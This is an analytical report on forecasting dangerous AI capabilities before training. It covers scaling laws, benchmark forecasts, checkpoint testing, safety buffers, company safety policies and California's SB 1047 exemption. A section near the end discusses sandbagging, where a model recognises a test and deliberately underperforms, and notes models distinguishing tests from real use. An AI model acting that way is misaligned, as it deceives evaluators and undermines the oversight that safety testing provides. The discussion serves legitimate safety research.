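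Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when the underlying progress is smooth. They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured, question by question, how closely the results followed training compute. On a benchmark of science questions, the probability a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 per cent when the researchers compared the right answer only with the wrong answers on offer, as a multiple-choice test does, and fell again when they marked each answer right or wrong.

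Scores are hard to forecast because the probabilities of wrong answers also change as models grow. A larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 2 to 4 per cent but that of a tempting wrong one from 1 to 5 per cent. It would then start getting the question wrong even though it had learned something about it. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting both probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues think that scaling laws for wrong answers might be possible, but they also found that a more gradual score did not restore the lost predictability, which makes the 2023 argument less reassuring.

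For a regulator, whether an abrupt gain could have been predicted matters more than whether it is "real". A smooth measure helps if a forecaster can identify it in advance and knows what value corresponds to danger, but it does not make the danger itself gradual. When a harmful act requires every step to succeed, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, even if it makes progress look artificially abrupt.

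### How well published forecasts have done

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. As loss fell, meaning that models got better at predicting text, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell, alternately rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to forecast, or showed no trend.

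They also compared two studies that had ten tasks in common, and the trends differed noticeably on three of them. For CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores moved up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. So a trend that holds in one laboratory's experiments may not hold in another's, and a regulator could not simply copy a published curve into a rule.

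The figure of 39 per cent may be too low, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if a straight line fitted the scores after a simple transformation of the loss. A more flexible method might predict some of the others. Their data also came from only two projects, and the models in one had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. They describe the unreliability as a problem with current practice that better techniques may overcome.

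*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives some support to that hope. It trained a neural network to make the forecasts without assuming a particular curve shape. The network's predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula. But the method extrapolates from a model's scores earlier in training, so it cannot make a forecast until training is under way.

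The link between loss and capability also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, reports that loss closely tracks capability across model sizes and designs as long as the pretraining data stay the same. The link is much weaker when the data differ, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with almost identical losses performed quite differently. Developers can keep the data fixed across the experiments leading up to one model, but they have less reason to do so from one generation to the next, because better data may be one of the improvements.

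One way around these difficulties is to forecast the frontier as a whole. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a model's release date instead of its compute, which companies now seldom publish. They predicted a single measure of general ability from the date, then used an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a particular benchmark from that measure. They tried two measures of general ability, a summary of scores on other benchmarks and a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. They tested the methods on 38 models in all, fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error (the root mean square) was 8.2 percentage points with the benchmark summary, 9.5 with the preference rating, and 11.9 when scores were forecast directly from compute.

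These are good results for such a simple method, but some of the test periods were only two months long, and a new frontier model may take much longer to plan and train. The researchers then made forecasts of future performance, shown below. The lower scores for January 2026 assume a simple set-up around the model, and the higher ones assume the best known set-up. The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench also assume the best known set-up.

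| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Milestone and expected date | 95 per cent interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% or 87% | 90%, in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% or 66% | 90%, in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

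The intervals range in length from about two years to nearly eight. The longest is too wide to help anyone decide whether a particular training run should go ahead.

Such a forecast can also be hard to score. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability well. Some of the problems had got into the training data of frontier models. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59 per cent of the 138, about a sixth of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model could therefore lose marks for correct work or gain them by remembering answers, so even a score of 87 per cent would be weak evidence that the forecasters had been right about programming ability. A benchmark score written into a rule could likewise stop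 measuring what it measured when the rule was written.

### Whether general progress predicts hazardous capabilities

Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task, because the irregularities partly cancel out. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen in which total performance on a large collection of tasks was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. This is a problem for safety assessment, because a regulator wants to know about a few specific abilities, and a model with ordinary average performance can be unusually good at one of them.

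Two recent models were better at hacking than earlier trends suggested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

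The revision alone greatly changes a forecast. Over one year, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies task length by about 2.8, while a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies it by nearly 6. Over two years, task length grows by factors of 8 and about 34. Someone who used AISI's best estimate to plan a training run in November 2025 would have needed to revise the plan three months later and again in the spring.

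General progress looked steadier over the same period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Extrapolating the index would have predicted the best models' general capabilities fairly well, but not that they would exceed AISI's projections for hacking.

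The contrast depends partly on how progress is measured. Anthropic's own capability index showed general progress speeding up. AISI's tasks cover a narrow range of skills. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI counts a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a fixed allowance of 2.5 million tokens. A different standard could give a different trend. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark the start of a new trend.

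General ability is clearly related to hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that skill in cyber-attack increasingly arises as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. A forecaster who expected models to improve at programming could therefore have expected them to improve at hacking too, but it was difficult to predict how much and how soon.

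Part of the surprise may come from tasks in which many steps must all succeed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, a model with an 85 per cent success rate on each step would complete the whole attack less than 1 per cent of the time, and a model with a 96 per cent rate would complete it 27 per cent of the time. Real steps are less uniform, ten runs is a small sample, and the simulated network had no active defences. But the calculation shows how a modest improvement in the component skills could greatly increase how often a model completes the attack.

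Dangerous capabilities are harder to predict when researchers measure them less often. A forecaster needs scores from earlier models, and there may be no useful scores for an ability that has only just begun to appear. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that developers would have to defend before anyone could rely on such a forecast. One is that the developer is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data, network design and training methods as well as compute. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be feasible if developers report honestly. Another is that the forecasts are accurate enough, which a developer could best show with a record of successful forecasts. They point out that no such record exists, and that models may become dangerous before there have been enough generations to build one.

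### How later improvements undo a forecast

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers only pretraining, a limitation that matters more now than it did in 2023. OpenAI reported that year that GPT-4's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining, and that the base model did as well on multiple-choice questions, on average, as the version trained with reinforcement learning. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which post-training produced large differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

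In the worked example, better post-training would shift the S-shaped curve without changing the pretraining loss. If a new method moves the middle of the curve from 1.90 to 1.93, a model with a loss of 1.93 completes 50 per cent of the tasks instead of 5 per cent. A developer who had predicted the loss perfectly would still misjudge the score by as much as the developer who misjudged the loss by 0.03.

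Tools can have a similar effect without any training. Pimpale and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold (the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work), and it scored about 33 per cent. With another group's scaffold, the same model scored 62.2 per cent. The 29-point gap is at least three times the typical error of Pimpale and colleagues' better forecasting methods, so a forecast that does not specify the scaffold omits a factor that can change the score by more than the forecast's own margin of error.

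A user can also apply more computation to each problem by letting the model reason for longer or make more attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 40 per cent of the time, and in a hundred attempts about 99 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if failures have few consequences and successes are easy to recognise, as is often the case in hacking. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for the growing use of this kind of computation, and they warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low.

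A developer can account for some of the effect of post-training in its forecast by stating which methods, tools and budget it assumes, and trying them on smaller models first. Those trials can mislead. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models trained with about 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer, and improved it only at around 10²³. Asking a model to reason step by step began to beat ordinary prompting at a similar scale. A developer who tested either technique on small models would have concluded that it was useless or harmful, and left it out of the forecast for the large one. Developers also can't include techniques invented after the model is finished.

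### What can be forecast, and how far ahead

The quantities that developers can predict best are the ones furthest from harm.

| Quantity | Evidence on accuracy | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, with the same data and methods | Highly accurate for GPT-4, according to OpenAI, but errors grow with the gap in compute | To a run with 10,000 times the compute, in the best published case |
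| Pass rate on problems that smaller models sometimes solve | Accurate for most groups of programming problems in the GPT-4 forecast | To a run with 1,000 times the compute |
| Score of the best models on a general benchmark | Typical error of 8 to 10 percentage points | Months; some of the tests covered only two |
| Date at which models reach a high score on a benchmark | 95 per cent intervals of about two to eight years | One to two years, with little precision |
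| Length of hacking task that models can complete | New models exceeded both of AISI's trend estimates | Less than six months in this case |
| A hazardous capability that smaller models do not show at all | No record of successful forecasts | Unknown |

A regulator could try to allow for errors of this size by leaving a margin. If the limit on a test were 50 per cent and the typical error 9.5 points, a margin of two typical errors would mean refusing any training run with a forecast score above 31 per cent. But an improvement in scaffolding as large as the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise a model's score from 31 per cent to 60. To cover that as well, the margin would have to be 48 points, and the regulator could approve only models forecast to score 2 per cent or less. The 9.5-point error also comes from forecasts of general benchmarks, and nobody has shown that forecasts of hazardous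 capabilities are as accurate.

Better evidence would be inexpensive to collect. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. Developers could record their forecasts for hazardous capabilities, along with the post-training and tools they assumed, and let someone independent compare the forecasts with the results. Regulators would then learn within a few generations of models how large the errors are and whether the forecasts tend to be too low, which matters more for safety than their average accuracy.

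## Can weaker models and checkpoints be tested in place of the finished model?

Forecasts of hazardous capabilities have no record of success, and they are likely to be least reliable when the planned model is far more capable than any existing one. A developer can make the forecast easier by taking smaller steps. It tests its best existing model, trains a slightly more capable one, tests that, and continues only if the results are reassuring. The decision to train each model still depends on tests of the previous one, but the developer has to predict only a short way ahead.

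Two papers from 2023 describe versions of this procedure. In one, Shevlane and colleagues propose a training risk assessment that uses earlier and experimental models to look for traits that get worse as models grow. If the results are worrying, the developer should delay a planned training run or pause one that has begun. Any resulting change to its training methods should remove the cause of the problem, not merely improve the scores. This matters especially in a series of tests, because a superficial fix would also make the next test less informative.

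Anderljung and colleagues recommend testing a model during training and immediately afterward, and they would also limit how much compute can increase from one model to the next. A safety standard could cap a new run's compute at some multiple of that used for the largest model "known to be safe", with an allowance for more efficient algorithms. If small-scale experiments suggested that the new model might be dangerous, the developer could test more checkpoints, or meet extra security conditions before starting the run.

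### What the stepwise argument needs

Mathematicians call this form of reasoning induction. They prove a statement for the first case, then prove that whenever it holds for one case it also holds for the next. Applied to a series of models, the argument needs three things to be true:

1. The first model in the series is safe.
2. A model's dangerous capabilities can grow only by a limited amount between one test and the next.
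3. The tests raise an alarm while the model is still further than that from being dangerous.

A developer who always stops at the alarm will then never train a dangerous model. But each step is an empirical judgement, without the certainty of a step in a mathematical proof, so the chances of error accumulate. If each step had an independent 2 per cent chance of going wrong, a series of ten would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one error.

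In 2023, developers could easily find a safe model to start from. Anthropic (2023) estimated in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Claude 2 and similar models did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. But a model can pass its tests and later prove more capable than they indicated. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a set of hacking tests. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer who had relied on the 5 per cent figure would have had to reconsider that model and every later one it had approved on that basis.

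For hacking, the newest models may no longer be a safe starting point, since OpenAI had evidence in August 2026 that Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold. A developer could restart from a weaker model. Or it could require only that each model be safe behind specified safeguards, but it would then have to show at every step that those safeguards still work against a stronger model.

Limiting the growth between tests requires a way to compare models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published rules of twelve companies, quotes a simple method from G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 presumes that its model is below a dangerous level if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below that level.

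Anderljung and colleagues considered using a similar comparison to decide which models a law should cover. They noted that a model trained with less compute and less data than a known safe model may still be more dangerous if it uses a better algorithm or better data. A regulator would therefore have to treat any difference in how the new model was trained as a possible risk, unless it could tell trivial differences from important ones. The information needed to tell them apart may be highly sensitive and hard to interpret.

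### How large a safety buffer has to be

Several companies have compared models by their effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A training run that uses twice the compute, with methods three times as efficient, has six times the effective compute. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

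Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning. It aimed for a safety buffer, so that a model that only just triggered the warning would still need about six times as much effective compute before it was dangerous enough to require the next level of security. Training could continue under that security if it was ready when the warning came, and otherwise Anthropic would pause.

Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, so that the alarm sounds at D/6. In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm at one test and passes. By the next test its effective compute has grown fourfold:

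4 × D/6 = 2/3 D

The alarm now sounds, and the model is still a third short of the dangerous level. But suppose that the developer has also improved its post-training, in a way that its measure of effective compute does not register, and that the improvement is worth another factor of three:

3 × 4 × D/6 = 2D

By the time the testers examine the model, it is at twice the dangerous level. In such a case, the 2023 policy required staff to lock down access to the weights immediately and senior executives to decide whether to delete them.

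If the buffer is b, the model is tested at every k-fold increase, and the unmeasured gain is g, then the model stays below D only if k × g is less than b. The table shows this for a buffer of six.

| Test at every | Unmeasured gain | Highest level before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold increase | None | 2/3 D |
| Fourfold increase | 1.5 times | D |
| Fourfold increase | 3 times | 2D |
| Twofold increase | None | 1/3 D |
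| Twofold increase | 3 times | D |

The factor of three is an illustration, but a plausible one. Barnett and Thiergart cite research in which improvements after training let models perform as well as much larger ones. A developer who tests at every fourfold increase would need a buffer of more than twelvefold to absorb a threefold gain.

The calculation also shows how much time testers have. Suppose that a run lasts 100 days, uses compute at a steady rate, and will end with ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, which was just below the alarm. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 10, and its first test is due on day 40. If training continues during the test, the model reaches D on day 60, so the testers have 20 days. Anthropic made its buffer larger than its testing interval to allow for training during tests. With the threefold gain, however, anyone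 who stole a checkpoint after day 20 and applied the better post-training would have a dangerous model, and the first test is not due until day 40.

All these figures depend on knowing where D is. Testers can observe that a model has failed a warning test, but to say that it is a factor of six from danger, they need to predict how the dangerous capability grows with compute, and that kind of forecast has the weakest record. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions about the exact buffer a developer should keep.

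### Whether warning signs appear in time

A safety buffer is useful only if a model shows measurable signs of a dangerous capability before it has that capability. Barnett and Thiergart call these signs precursor capabilities. For example, finding simple flaws in software might be a precursor to breaking into a well-defended network. They argue that company policies assume that measurable precursors exist and that testers will detect them before the dangerous capability arrives. In their reading, the first policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed a safety buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2024 policy relied on one implicitly.

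Testing weaker models and checkpoints can fail if a dangerous capability follows its precursor too closely for a test to fall between them. SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI reasoned that some other ability could change the risk over a threefold increase or less, so a developer who tested at every fourfold increase might see no sign of the ability in one test and find it fully developed in the next.

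A precursor can also appear at the same time as the dangerous capability, when one improvement produces both. For example, a training method that helps a model keep track of long tasks might simultaneously improve its scores on short hacking exercises and its ability to carry out a full attack. Better elicitation can do the same without any further training. More frequent tests would help if the precursor appeared shortly before the dangerous capability, but not if they appeared together.

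Barnett and Thiergart conclude that the assumptions behind precursor tests are unjustifiable. That conclusion seems too strong for dangerous tasks that consist of steps a tester can name. In the earlier calculation for a 32-step attack, a model that almost never completed the whole attack already completed most of the steps, so measuring the steps would have given a tester warning.

But an alarm based on the steps may go off for many models that are nowhere near completing an attack, which gives the developer a reason to reset it. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if an analysis found that an alarm had been too cautious and the model was not close to dangerous, the company could write new tests, update its policy and continue. That is sensible when the alarm was too cautious, but the company making that judgment also wants to continue.

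Precursor tests are also weaker when a model can reach a dangerous result by an unexpected route. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model with most of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the missing ones from material in its prompt. Nobody can write precursor tests for the steps of an attack that no human expert has thought of.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI set a shorter interval than Anthropic in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes its promise to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". SaferAI called this a substantial improvement on Anthropic's fourfold interval. In the 100-day example, OpenAI's interval would mean tests on days 20, 40 and 80 instead of day 40 alone.

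Neither interval is still in use. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but replaced the three-month deadline with six months of accumulated improvements to post-training. It had found that the shorter deadline led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and developing better methods. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

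Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, sets no compute interval. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. The reports don't have to cover a model that is still in training and not yet in use. Anthropic writes that it currently cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

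The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitments about how to respond to a bad result. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The current one commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in others. Anthropic argues that the world might end up less safe if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections. Thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

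*Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI changed its tests because it wanted evaluations it could run more frequently. Advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based on doublings of compute would detect few of these improvements. Version 2 of the framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to internal agents that are a substantial advance. During development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint to assess if its forecasts and threat analysis suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

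This makes the test depend on the forecast. If OpenAI wrongly predicts that a model will be harmless, the rule does not require the test during training that could have revealed the mistake. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also makes risk assessment during development optional. Such assessment "may take place", while models in the framework's scope undergo a set of evaluations before deployment.

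The table shows what several companies' policies provide for during training. Anthropic's entry is from July 2026, and the others are from the versions that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company | Tests during training |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No set interval |
| OpenAI | On a selected checkpoint, if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release |
| Google DeepMind | At various moments; the end of a pretraining or post-training run may trigger them |
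| Microsoft | A quick assessment during pretraining and another after it, with deeper tests if the model shows frontier capabilities |
| Meta | A first set of tests on an early checkpoint, with more if the model does well enough |
| Amazon | Continuing tests, including during training |
| Naver | A goal of quarterly tests, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |

Companies can do more than their policies require, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with the check that caught the fault in a Mythos training run. But the move from fixed intervals to judgement makes the promises harder to enforce, because nobody outside a company can easily tell whether a forecast should have prompted a test. When a test is due at every fourfold increase, an auditor with the company's training records can work out whether one is overdue.

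### Why a checkpoint can look weaker than the finished model

A model partway through pretraining has not yet had the post-training that teaches it to follow instructions, use tools or work through long problems. It may fail a test because it misinterprets the task, even though it has most of the relevant knowledge. Performance also may not rise in step with compute during a run, according to Anthropic's 2023 policy, so a checkpoint that has used half the compute is not equivalent to a finished model trained with half the compute.

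The obvious remedy is to copy the checkpoint, give the copy some quick post-training and test it. Anthropic promised to fine-tune models for its tests during training, and suggested that at higher levels of danger it might put each checkpoint through the full process. It also counted a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1 per cent of the total training budget could make it dangerous. This is a good standard for the risk of theft, because a thief could probably afford that much, but it does not cover the longer reinforcement learning that the developer may already be planning.

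Testing a checkpoint after quick post-training can also give the wrong result. If early checkpoints respond to fine-tuning like the small models in Wei and colleagues' example, a tester could see no benefit from a method that will greatly help the finished model.

Full post-training would avoid much of this error, but it is slow and expensive. It also requires the tester to make a copy as close as possible to the finished model ahead of time, and if that copy can hack, it can do so during the test. Containment therefore has to be ready before the first checkpoint test, as Anthropic's incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

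### When capabilities grow faster than testers can work

Reinforcement learning is especially hard to fit into a rule based on compute. Suppose a developer adds a stage of reinforcement learning that uses 5 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Total training compute rises by only 5 per cent, far short of the doubling at which a rule might require another test. But if the new stage makes the model as capable as one trained with three times the compute, the developer has already used half of a sixfold buffer.

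Effective compute should in principle include such a gain. In 2023 Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as a model's loss on test data, but reinforcement learning can make a model better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text. The company's later policy used automated tests in risky domains to measure growth in effective compute, and counted post-training improvements in months. Anthropic explained, as quoted by METR, that it did not yet have a metric for the effect of those improvements.

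Scheduling tests by months works poorly when progress is fast. If hacking ability grew at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the tasks a model can complete would become 2.4 times as long between two tests six months apart.

A better approach is to use quick tests to decide when to run slow ones. Microsoft does this with its early assessments, and Google DeepMind uses automated benchmarks to look for meaningful new capabilities. A developer can run such tests every few days during reinforcement learning, at little cost, and call in experts when the scores rise. But a quick test is likely to use a simple scaffold, which for GPT-4 Turbo could have meant reporting 5 per cent instead of 71 per cent.

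Some dangers still require slow tests. Anthropic expected in 2023 that testing properly for catastrophic misuse would take experts many dozens of hours on each topic, and might also involve comparing people with and without access to the model. A developer can pause training until the results are in, but in the 100-day run with a test at every doubling, three 20-day tests would extend the run to 160 days. If training continues during the tests, the buffer has to be large enough to cover the capabilities the model gains in the meantime.

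### Models that behave differently when tested

In the simplest case, which involves no deception, a model may decline a test it could have passed because its developers trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Testers can avoid this by using a version without the safety training, and Anthropic and OpenAI both include a similar measure in their policies.

Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, is harder to deal with. Barnett and Thiergart discuss fine-tuning as a remedy. Training the model on correct answers should make it difficult for the model to keep performing below its ability. They think this might work for skills that humans can demonstrate, such as exploiting known flaws in software, but testers have no correct answers to train the model on when no human has the skill.

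Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, would undermine a series of tests more than a single one. Each step relies on the tests to reveal dangerous capabilities, and a model that hid them once could do so again at every later test as they grew. The long record of clean results might then make the developer more confident.

A developer therefore needs a separate, earlier warning of the ability to sandbag. Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities includes two relevant skills, deceiving people and telling whether one is in training, under evaluation or in use. A model that clearly lacks these skills is unlikely to be hiding others, so developers can mostly trust its results. Once a model has them, a poor score on a hacking test is no longer good evidence that it cannot hack. Some models may already have reached that point, since the *International AI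 Safety Report 2026* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

A series of checkpoints can help testers notice a model that is holding back on hacking tests. Programming and hacking skills usually improve together, so testers have a reason to investigate if programming scores keep rising from one checkpoint to the next while hacking scores level off or fall. Safety training can produce the same pattern, so they would have to repeat the comparison on versions without that training. The comparison would not expose a model that had held back since the first checkpoint, or one that also held back in programming.

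## What happened when a bill required a safety finding before training?

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required companies planning very large training runs to decide beforehand whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities in the finished model. Developers could have used an existing model as evidence about one they had not yet trained. Business groups objected that the requirement would make frontier training impossible. They had misread the bill, but in June a state Assembly committee removed the requirement, partly for the reason they gave. Both houses passed the amended bill in August, and the governor vetoed it.

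### The positive safety determination

An early version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dated 8 April, applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough compute to match the performance of a model trained with that many operations in 2024. Wiener believed that the largest existing models had used about a tenth of that amount, so the duties would have applied to future models.

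Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The bill defined a hazardous capability by the harm it could enable:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
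- at least $500 million of damage from cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A model that merely repeated information easily found in a library would not qualify.

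The developer also had to leave "a reasonable margin for safety". This resembles the safety buffers in company policies, but the bill did not specify the margin's size or unit of measurement. It left those to the developer's judgement and future official guidance.

The finding was even harder to make because the bill required it to allow for later modifications, which included further training, new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. A developer therefore had to consider both the model it planned to train and the models other people might make from it, including by adding better scaffolds.

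The April text exempted "derivative" models from most duties and set no limit on how much further training counted as a modification. Read literally, it would have let a company take someone else's published model, train it for ten times as long, and avoid the duties that apply before training. By June the bill treated a model as new if fine-tuning had used more than 25 per cent of the original training compute.

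### From excluding a possibility to giving reasonable assurance

Later in April the California Legislature renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" and changed "require" to "authorize". A developer no longer had to consider whether its planned model qualified, and could instead accept the duties that applied to models without an exemption. The new name also described the finding more accurately, since its purpose was to relieve the developer of duties.

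The 5 June version of the California bill also changed the standard. The developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than reasonably exclude that possibility. The bill now stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

A developer that puts the chance of a hazardous capability at 2 per cent would struggle to say that it had reasonably excluded the possibility. It might still be able to give reasonable assurance, as an auditor can sign a company's accounts without guaranteeing that they contain no error. The amendment did not specify whether 2 per cent was low enough, and it might not be for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. But the amendment did remove the suggestion that a developer had to know before training that the model would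 not have the capability, which nobody can know.

### How a planned model could qualify by comparison

The bill named one way for a model to qualify for the exemption before training. The planned model qualified if it would perform worse than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and would not have greater general capability. The reference could be a model below the compute threshold that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a covered model that already had the exemption.

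This is a sensible way around the problem because the developer only has to forecast that its model will be weaker than an existing one, not exactly what the new model will be able to do.

For example, a company some way behind the frontier might plan to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the bill's threshold. Suppose a competitor had already trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, tested it, found no hazardous capabilities and obtained an exemption. If the company expected its own model to score about 15 points lower on every benchmark, it could certify this under penalty of perjury, explain its reasons, and train without the bill's special precautions.

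Even this case is uncertain, because the model had to score lower on *all* the benchmarks. Published forecasts of benchmark scores have typically been wrong by 8 to 10 points. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9 points, a model forecast to score 15 points lower has about a 95 per cent chance of doing so on any one benchmark. With ten benchmarks and independent errors, the chance that it scores lower on every one is only about 60 per cent. Errors on different benchmarks tend to go in the same direction, so the true chance would be higher, but a single unexpectedly good result would still invalidate the comparison.

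Under the bill, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped.

Suppose a frontier company plans to use 10²⁷ operations and expects its model to beat every existing one. The comparison fails because every possible reference model is weaker, however harmless the new model turns out to be. The first developers to cross the threshold would have been in this position, because no covered model would yet have had an exemption. Only an unusual model could have avoided this problem, such as one that used a great deal of compute to learn a narrow subject and remained weak at everything else.

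The frontier developer would have had to train under the full set of duties and test the model afterwards. If the tests found no dangerous capabilities, it could then claim the exemption, and its model could serve as a reference for followers. The bill divided the work fairly sensibly, since the few companies extending the frontier would produce new safety evidence that the companies behind them could reuse.

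The comparison could miss a specialised danger, because a later model trained on unusually good biological data might score lower on general benchmarks and still be better at designing a pathogen. The June amendments also introduced a drafting error by deleting the only mention of benchmarks from the definition of a covered model, although the clause referred to benchmarks "relevant under" that definition. A developer would have had to guess which tests counted until a state agency published guidance on benchmarks for the exemption, which was due by July 2026.

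### Whether a developer could train without the finding

It could. A developer that could not make the finding, or after April chose not to try, had to take precautions before training and maintain them until the model qualified. Under the April text it had to:

1. protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers
2. be able to shut down every copy in its possession promptly
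3. follow official guidance and industry best practice
4. write a safety and security protocol, setting out its tests, the results that would count as reassuring, and the conditions for a shutdown
5. put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, and review it every year
6. send the protocol to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division
7. refrain from starting to train if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

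The developer would have sent the protocol to the agency but would not have needed the agency's approval to begin training. The protocol could allow for a model with a hazardous capability if it gave reasonable assurance that the developer's safeguards would prevent serious harm.

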